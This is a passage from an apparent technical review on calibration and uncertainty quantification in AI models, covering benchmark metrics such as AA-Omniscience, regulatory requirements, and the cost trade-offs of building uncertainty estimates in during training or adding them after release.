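They argue that these scores are easy to report, because expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC need only two inputs for each question: a confidence and a judgement of whether the answer is right. Multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and programming tests already supply the judgement. In their view, the scores are missing from results tables more because of habit than difficulty. In machine translation, they note, researchers have long had methods that predict a translation's quality without a reference text, yet rarely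 report those predictions beside the main score.

They also argue that the gap harms research. Researchers use models to grade other models, to generate training data, and to choose which examples to label based on how confident a model is. If that confidence is wrong, the grades may be biased, the next model may learn from confident errors, and people may spend their time labelling the wrong examples.

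The confidence input is harder to standardize than the proposal suggests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense themselves stress that token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging are not interchangeable. A leaderboard would mislead readers if it ranked one developer's ECE from token probabilities against another's from stated percentages. They ask evaluators to say which signal they tested and want standard prompts for stated confidence.

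Adding a single calibration column to a leaderboard also requires choosing a metric. If that metric were ECE, a model could score well by attaching the same confidence to every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the confidence values themselves. However, rescaling can correct those values but not the ranking, which AUROC measures. Reporting both ECE and AUROC, or adding the Brier score, would give customers more information.

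The proposal doesn't yet cover long free-form answers, where researchers still disagree about what counts as correct and what the confidence should refer to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want calibration reported on the simpler tasks while that research continues.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best-known independent figures on whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test works as follows:

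1. The model gets a question that calls for a short, exact answer, with no search tools. The instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.
2. A second model classifies the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.
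3. The evaluator counts the four classes as $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$, and computes two scores.

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

This rate varied widely between models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT figures are for maximum reasoning effort.

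The 59% figure is different from the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are wrong, and the table shows how much the two quantities can differ. The last column and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores, and the last column leaves out partial answers. The results for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's current results page.

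| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 13% |

Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but there are few of them, so it still has the highest net score of any model on the test. Argon's answers are the most reliable in the table, but it answers only about half of the questions correctly. A lawyer might prefer Fable if they check every citation, but Argon if they can't.

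Models have improved quickly on this test. When Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Scores on the current version aren't directly comparable, but it is harder for most models because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Reducing guessing doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate.

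### Willingness to abstain is not calibration

Jackson and colleagues say their test measures "knowledge calibration", but it doesn't record how confident a model is in any of its answers, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated.

Two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions and have identical, perfectly calibrated confidence: 90% on 40 questions, 60% on another 40 and 10% on the last 20. The bold model answers only when its confidence is above 50%, and the cautious one only when it is above 80%.

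| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Cautious | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |

The rates differ by a factor of eight because the models use different thresholds. The bold model's threshold even maximizes this test's net score, which subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate and poor calibration. Suppose it is asked 100 questions, abstains on 50 and answers the other 50, getting 48 right. Its hallucination rate is 4% of the answers it gave, whatever confidence it stated. If it stated 60% confidence in each answer, it would be underconfident by 36 percentage points.

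The rate also varies with the effort setting. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%, well below those of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have put it fourth among the 36 models in their original test.

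The rate can also rise when a model answers another question correctly. If the bold model guessed on one more question and got it right, its rate would rise from 50% to 51%, because the denominator would shrink from 40 to 39 while the number of errors stayed the same. This affects developers' incentives because the firm's overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, an extra guess is worthwhile for the bold model only if it has at least a 77% chance of being right. The index therefore discourages wild guesses, unlike the common benchmarks that score both abstentions and errors as zero, but it doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately.

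Artificial Analysis could test calibration with the same questions by asking the model for a probability with each answer. It would also need to ask for a probability on questions where the model abstains, or the result would cover only the questions it answered.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, and its strictest testing duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, give users the information they need to interpret the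 output.

Neither article mentions calibration or requires a confidence estimate with each output. A provider could declare that its system is right 92% of the time without saying whether the system flags any of the other 8% as uncertain. It could also declare ECE among its metrics, since the Act doesn't prescribe which ones to use. The Act leaves much of the detail to European technical standards, so a standard could make calibration part of the expected evidence.

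These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Since August 2025, the Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, its term for most foundation models. They must document the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. If the Act classes a model as a systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it and document the results. The Act doesn't list calibration among the things developers must report. So a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must declare the tool's accuracy, but if it wants to know how far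 to trust the model's confidence, it may have to measure that itself.

### Guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals when they apply to sell a device. FDA guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements another way. But many devices need the agency's permission before sale, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow its recommendations.

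A confidence interval for a device's performance expresses a different kind of uncertainty from the confidence attached to a single output. If a device finds 90 of 100 tumours, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%. This shows a doctor how precisely the manufacturer has measured the average, but not which of today's scans the device is likely to have misread.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, calls for performance tests "with associated measures of uncertainty", along with comparisons to benchmarks and documented results. It is voluntary and sets no limit on calibration error. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI addresses overconfidence more directly by listing false content that a model states confidently among the risks an organization should manage. The supplement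 is also voluntary, as is the National Academies' advice to the Department of Energy to quantify uncertainty from the outset.

For now, a buyer's surest way to get calibration figures from a developer is to ask for them in the contract. The buyer should specify the confidence signal, the type of question and the prompt, because a request for "calibration results" would be too vague, and should ask for a ranking measure as well as ECE. The contract should also require new figures whenever the developer changes the model.

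## What does uncertainty cost when built in, and when added after release?

Building UQ into a model mostly requires extra training by the developer. Adding it after release mostly requires the deployer to obtain checked answers and, with some methods, to run more computation for every query. Some added methods need so little computation that building UQ in rarely saves money on computation alone. The extra training is therefore usually justified only if it produces better uncertainty estimates, and in tests on image classifiers, a simple correction after training removed much of the advantage that built-in methods had in this respect.

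### Who pays for what

The developer trains the model, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a grid operator, uses it. Either of them, or a cloud company, may host it.

| Cost | Built in before release | Added after release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | From under 1% more time to several complete runs | Nothing, or the training of a probe or a second model | Developer if built in, usually deployer if added |
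| Memory | Up to a full copy of the model for each ensemble member | Very little for a probe, a full copy for a second model | Host |
| Computation per query | One pass through the model or several | Almost nothing for a rescaled score, often ten or more answers for sampling | Host, who may pass it on to the deployer |
| Delay | Longer if several passes run one after another | The same | Users |
| Checked answers | A test set for each domain | A test set and a calibration set for each domain | Mostly the deployer |
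| Validation after an update | Repeated tests | Repeated tests and a new fit | Developer and deployer |
| Accuracy | Sometimes lower | Unchanged if the method leaves the answers alone | Users |
| Access to weights | Always necessary | Necessary for probes and gradients, but not for sampling | Deployers of closed models, who have fewer methods to choose from |

Whether uncertainty quantification (UQ) is built in or added after release, it needs checked answers from each domain and new tests after each update. The National Academies warn that retraining or revalidating a large model across several scientific fields takes a lot of energy and computing. They add that closed weights and restricted data often prevent rigorous UQ in partnerships with industry. Every training-based method that Ou and colleagues list also needs access to the model's weights, so a customer who can see only the model's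 text output has to add UQ afterwards.

Post-hoc methods also use up data. According to *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which covers models that read pulse signals, users of these methods don't have to train and validate a new model, but they do have to set aside calibration cases not used in training or validation.

The computing costs differ greatly even within one route. Gillis and Trappenberg list them as multiples of the cost of one ordinary model.

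| Method | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 2 | 1 for each sample |
| Dropout sampling | 1 | 1 for each sample |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | No new training, but a calibration set | 1 |
| Conformal prediction | No new training, but a calibration set | Almost nothing extra |

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use the same amount of compute, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from the extra training. A fair comparison for an ensemble of five models is a single model with five times the training compute of each member, but few comparisons in the literature include one.

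### Four methods on a vision model

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, measured the cost of four methods on SAM2, Meta's foundation model for outlining objects in images. They attached a small decoder that assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or pedestrian, and fine-tuned the combined model on street scenes. They then compared the plain model with these methods:

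- Test-time augmentation runs the model on flipped and rescaled copies of an image and compares the results.
- Dropout sampling runs the model ten times with dropout switched on.
- A sub-ensemble has ten decoders that share one encoder.
- An evidential network has a second output that estimates how much evidence supports each class.

Test-time augmentation works on any finished model. Dropout sampling requires dropout layers in the network, and the other two methods require training new parts.

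In the table, accuracy is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. "Errors flagged" is the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty is above the median for their image.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Errors flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 76.6% | 0.95% | 76% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.76% | 81% | 203 ms |
| Dropout sampling | 76.1% | 1.30% | 80% | 656 ms |
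| Sub-ensemble | 74.4% | 0.65% | 92% | 315 ms |
| Evidential network | 70.8% | 4.97% | 51% | 73 ms |

The sub-ensemble gave the best uncertainty estimates, but it took more than five times as long as the plain model and lost two points of accuracy. Part of that loss may come from training only one of the ten decoders on each batch of images, which gave each decoder about a tenth of the usual training. The evidential network needed the least compute to run but was the least useful. It gave 51% of the wrong pixels an uncertainty score above the median, which is no better than chance, since a random score would do the same for about half of them.

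A method can be too slow to use, however good it is. The model can process about 17 images a second on its own but fewer than two with dropout sampling, which is too slow for a moving car.

The researchers repeated the comparison with models trained and tested on indoor scenes. They also tested the street models on street scenes with artificial rain and fog, which those models had not seen in training. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

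| Method | Indoor scenes | Streets in rain | Streets in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 43.6 / 16.8 | 46.7 / 5.1 | 54.0 / 3.1 |
| Test-time augmentation | 43.6 / 3.0 | 49.0 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 7.5 |
| Dropout sampling | 38.2 / 13.2 | 49.4 / 5.3 | 54.5 / 5.7 |
| Sub-ensemble | 39.1 / 11.2 | 45.7 / 7.1 | 51.1 / 4.8 |
| Evidential network | 37.9 / 7.1 | 40.9 / 12.2 | 51.0 / 14.3 |

Test-time augmentation improved calibration in rain but worsened it in fog. The sub-ensemble was the best calibrated on clear streets, but worse calibrated than the plain model in both rain and fog. The deployer therefore still has to test either method in each new domain. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which would have added almost nothing to the time per image and might have corrected much of the plain model's 16.8% calibration error indoors.

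### Engineering surrogates

Engineers use neural networks as fast substitutes, or surrogates, for slow physics simulators. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of estimating uncertainty in a surrogate for the airflow around cars. Engineers must choose any of the three before or during training. The first replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process and adds an output for the typical size of the remaining error. The second is a form of dropout sampling that learns how often to switch units off, and the third is an ensemble of five networks.

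The researchers trained every model on 3,252 fastback cars. They then added a post-hoc step that multiplied the stated uncertainty for each output by a constant fitted to 100 other fastbacks. The ranges in the table should cover 95% of the true values.

| | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Copies to store | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Evaluations per case | 1 | 20 | 5 |
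| Coverage before rescaling | 90% | 51% | 68% |
| Coverage after rescaling | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage after rescaling, estate cars | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty with error | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| AUROC for telling estate cars from fastbacks | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Before rescaling, the Gaussian process looked far better than the other two methods. Rescaling with 100 checked cases removed that lead on fastbacks. It left the rank correlations unchanged, so the Gaussian process remained the best guide to where on a car's surface the prediction was wrong, and it needed only one evaluation. The ensemble required more computation, but its ranges remained reliable on estate cars, which no model had seen in training, and its uncertainty best distinguished them from fastbacks.

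Most of the Gaussian process's initial lead came from the added error output. The part of its uncertainty due to missing knowledge was only about a tenth as large as the total. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from a simpler output that predicts the size of the error.

The number of evaluations also limits how precisely a sampling method can measure spread. Under idealized assumptions, Tangsali and colleagues estimate a typical error in the spread of 16% with 20 dropout passes and 35% with five ensemble members. Dropout users can improve precision later by running more passes, while ensemble users have to train more networks.

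The ensemble needs five evaluations per case and dropout needs 20, but it takes many cases for that saving to offset the ensemble's extra training. For a rough estimate, suppose that training on one car takes as much compute as three evaluations. Each training run went through 3,252 cars 100 times, so the four extra runs took as much compute as about 3.9 million evaluations. At a saving of 15 evaluations per case, the ensemble would use less total compute than dropout after about 260,000 cases, or sooner if the training used only part of each car's surface.

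None of the methods consistently reduced accuracy on cars. On a second dataset, of airflow around wings, the average error was 8.2% for the plain network, 8.5% for the Gaussian process and 18.1% for dropout. Rescaling also failed on the wing data when the wings met the air at steeper or shallower angles than in training, with typical errors 4.7 times the stated uncertainty for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout.

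### A break-even calculation

Suppose that building UQ into a language model adds $200,000 to its training and nothing to each query. The alternative is to sample extra answers after release, which adds $0.002 per query. (All the prices in this example are invented.) The two routes cost the same at

$$\frac{200{,}000}{0.002} = 100 \text{ million queries}.$$

A chatbot with a million queries a day reaches 100 million in 100 days. A specialist tool with 10,000 a day would take about 27 years, so its developer should sample.

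A probe that reads the model's hidden state can replace the sampling. It costs $5,000 for labels and training, plus $0.000001 per query, for a total of $5,100 after 100 million queries. Building uncertainty into the model would then save money only after 195 billion queries, which would take the chatbot more than 500 years, so computing costs alone are no longer a reason to build it in.

Better uncertainty estimates could still justify the cost of the extra training. If the built-in method prevents one more error per 10,000 queries than the probe, and each error costs $100, it saves an additional $0.01 per query and recovers that training cost after about 20 million queries. The break-even point depends far more on the number and cost of the errors prevented than on the price of computing, and experiments on small models provide little evidence about either for a large model in use.

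### Updates and new domains

If each new version of a model needs the extra training again, the built-in method has to save enough compared with sampling to offset that training before the next update. For a model that the developer replaces every three months, this takes about 1.1 million queries a day.

New domains work in the opposite direction, because an added method often needs a new fit in each one. Let $B$ be the cost of the extra training for one version of the model, $N$ the number of queries it serves, and $d$ the number of domains. An added method costs $c$ per query and $f$ to fit in each domain. If the built-in method needs no local fit, it is cheaper when

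$$cN + df > B.$$

For the probe, $c$ is close to zero and $f$ is $5,000, so building uncertainty in becomes cheaper than adding it after release at about 40 domains. But that saving disappears if the built-in estimates also need local calibration at the same cost. The failures in rain, in fog and at unfamiliar wing angles suggest that they will often need it.

Validation can cost more than either method. If each test in one domain costs $10,000, testing a model in five domains after each of four yearly updates costs $200,000 a year, as much as the extra training for one version. This cost is the same for both methods, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but a budget that omits it will be far too low.

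The 40 domains may belong to 40 different customers. Building uncertainty estimates into the model could then save each customer $5,000, while the developer pays the whole $200,000. Unless customers pay more for a model with good uncertainty estimates, the developer has little reason to provide them. A developer could also train one probe and offer its scores to every customer. This costs far less than building the estimates in, but each customer would still have to check the scores on its own cases.

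### How much a late correction removes

If training for calibration gives better estimates, the advantage should remain after every model receives the easiest correction, temperature scaling. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, tested this on classifiers trained in eight ways. On the CIFAR image datasets, temperature scaling reduced the spread in expected calibration error (ECE) between training methods from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1.

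The table shows log loss, where lower is better, for one type of network. Label smoothing trains a model to give the right answer a probability slightly below 100%. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right with high confidence. Neighbourhood smoothing, the paper's own method, penalizes a model for making different predictions on examples that it represents as similar.

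| Training | CIFAR-10, before correction | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before correction | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.879 | 0.807 |
| Label smoothing | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.839 | 0.837 |
| Focal loss | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 0.175 | 0.157 | 0.776 | 0.761 |

Label smoothing beat ordinary training on both datasets before the correction but was worse on both after it, so a developer who chose it for its calibration would have ended up with a worse model. The correction also removed almost all of focal loss's 20% lead over ordinary training on CIFAR-10, though focal loss kept a lead of about 5% on CIFAR-100.

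*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) explains why calibrating a model during training overlaps with calibrating it afterward. The paper proves that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss combined with a step that raises the model's confidence. Because the loss includes this step, the model learns to be underconfident on its training data. Models tend to be more overconfident on new data, which partly offsets this underconfidence. The confidence-raising step closely resembles temperature scaling, which makes the same kind of adjustment after training.

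Neighbourhood smoothing kept more of its advantage after the correction. It still had a lower log loss than ordinary training in all 11 main tests, although its lead on CIFAR-10 in the table is tiny. Horowitz and Gal's analysis suggests that this is because making similar examples agree can average out errors that differ between them, but can't remove overconfidence that they all share. Temperature scaling can remove that shared overconfidence but not the differing errors, so the two methods complement each other.

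The method added less than 1% to the time of a single training run on CIFAR, but the developer has to try several values for the strength of the penalty and for when to start applying it. Repeated runs are practical for a small classifier but not for pretraining a large model. The gains before correction were also much smaller on text and tables (0.4% to 1.3%) than on images (3.9% to 11.7%).

### Training the correction with the model

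A developer can also train the correction and the model together. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, treat the network's last layer as the correction and train it at a lower learning rate than the rest. That rate is the only added setting, and the method needs no separate calibration set. They compared it with temperature scaling on image classifiers trained from scratch.

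| Test | Temperature scaling: accuracy | Temperature scaling: log loss | Joint training: accuracy | Joint training: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 0.38 | 89.9% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 1.78 | 70.5% | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 74.3% | 1.19 | 68.8% | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 45.9% | 3.32 | 44.1% | 2.88 |
| 40 facial attributes | 89.9% | 0.24 | 90.8% | 0.21 |

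Joint training was clearly better on CIFAR-100, where it also raised accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two methods tied on log loss, and a more flexible post-hoc correction did better than both, with a log loss of 0.28. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, joint training lost more than five points of accuracy, which a developer who tested only on clean images would not have noticed.

The strongest practical argument for joint training comes from the model that predicts 40 facial attributes, such as whether a person has big lips. The post-hoc method needed a separate correction for each attribute, while joint training needed none. Joint training could save a similar amount of work on a foundation model with many fixed outputs, though nobody has shown that it works at that scale.

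Evidence from medicine also favours combining the two routes. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) studied networks that estimate blood pressure from an optical pulse sensor. Networks trained to output a distribution had much better uncertainty estimates, but these still needed checking on data from other sources. Among the networks that used dropout sampling, recalibration helped most for those not trained to output a distribution, and it generally helped more on harder outside datasets.

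The pattern was similar for language models. The calibration reward RLCR and added classifiers gave close results on familiar questions, but RLCR did better on unfamiliar ones.

### Do late fixes cost more?

Software engineers have long taught, on weaker evidence than the idea's reputation suggests, that a fault costs far more to fix late in a project than early. If that also held for AI models, it would support the National Academies' advice to integrate UQ from the outset. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) traced nearly every citation for the effect to one book, *Software Engineering Economics*, and its related works, and found only nine sources with data from real projects, most of them old.

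Some of those data show little effect. At NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in one, a 25% increase. Critical faults may behave differently.

The comparison with software is also loose. A late software fix can be expensive because other code has come to depend on the faulty part. Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's answers, so it affects little else, although anyone who uses the confidence scores will have to set new thresholds. But replacing the model's attention mechanism after release would require retraining the model.

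Timing matters most for things that a developer can't recreate later, such as checkpoints, the version of the model from before safety training, and records of how the team chose its data. Saving them takes only storage and some discipline. The National Academies also recommend building models from modules with fixed interfaces, so that testers can replace one part and leave the rest unchanged. This could reduce the work of validating each update, but only if the rules allow partial tests. The committee's requalification rule leaves unclear whether such tests would be enough.

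### Costs over a model's whole life

No published study appears to compare built-in and added UQ over the whole life of a deployed model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) comes closest, but it compares ways of maintaining a model. It follows the model through nine years of data and charges 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration. Retraining every year costs 45 units. A policy that intervenes only occasionally ranks cases about as well, with steadier performance, at a reported cost of 12. (The one retraining and two recalibrations it lists would add up to 7, but either figure is far below 45.)

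The result suggests that occasional recalibration can replace most routine retraining. However, the prices are assumed, and retraining a large foundation model might cost thousands of times as much as recalibrating it. The calculation also leaves out the cost of wrong predictions.

A full comparison would develop two versions of the same pretrained model with equal computing budgets, one with uncertainty quantification built in and the other with it added after release. It would follow both versions through the same updates and new domains, and count labels, staff time, delays and errors as well as computing. A company that already runs a model with millions of users could collect most of these figures.

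### When each route is reasonable

Until someone does this, the choice depends on the situation.

| Situation | Reasonable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer sees only the model's text | Add sampling, or compare answers with other models | Built-in methods need the weights |
| The model's scores already rank answers well in the domain | Add a correction of scale | A few hundred checked answers are often enough |
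| The provider replaces the model every few months | Add | Each version has little time to repay extra training |
| Heavy use, and only sampling gives useful scores | Build in | The cost of sampling grows with every query |
| Answers must arrive within milliseconds | Build in an output that needs one pass | There is no time for repeated evaluations |
| The model predicts quantities, and outcomes are plentiful | Build in a range or distribution, then check its coverage | Training can score the whole distribution at little extra cost |
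| Unfamiliar inputs are likely and errors are expensive | Combine an ensemble or a calibration reward with local calibration | Rescaling can't supply missing information about which answers are wrong |

For a developer already planning reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the main added expenses of a calibration reward are longer outputs and extra tests. Changing pretraining needs stronger evidence, because a mistake there is far more expensive to reverse.

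Developers can keep costs down by first testing a score that the model already produces, such as the probability of its answer, on a few hundred checked cases from the intended domain. If the score ranks answers well enough for the decisions that depend on it, they only need to correct its scale. Otherwise, they can try a probe or sampling. Before paying for extra training of the full model, they can test that training on a smaller model against the best of these methods, with the same scale correction and computing budget for both.
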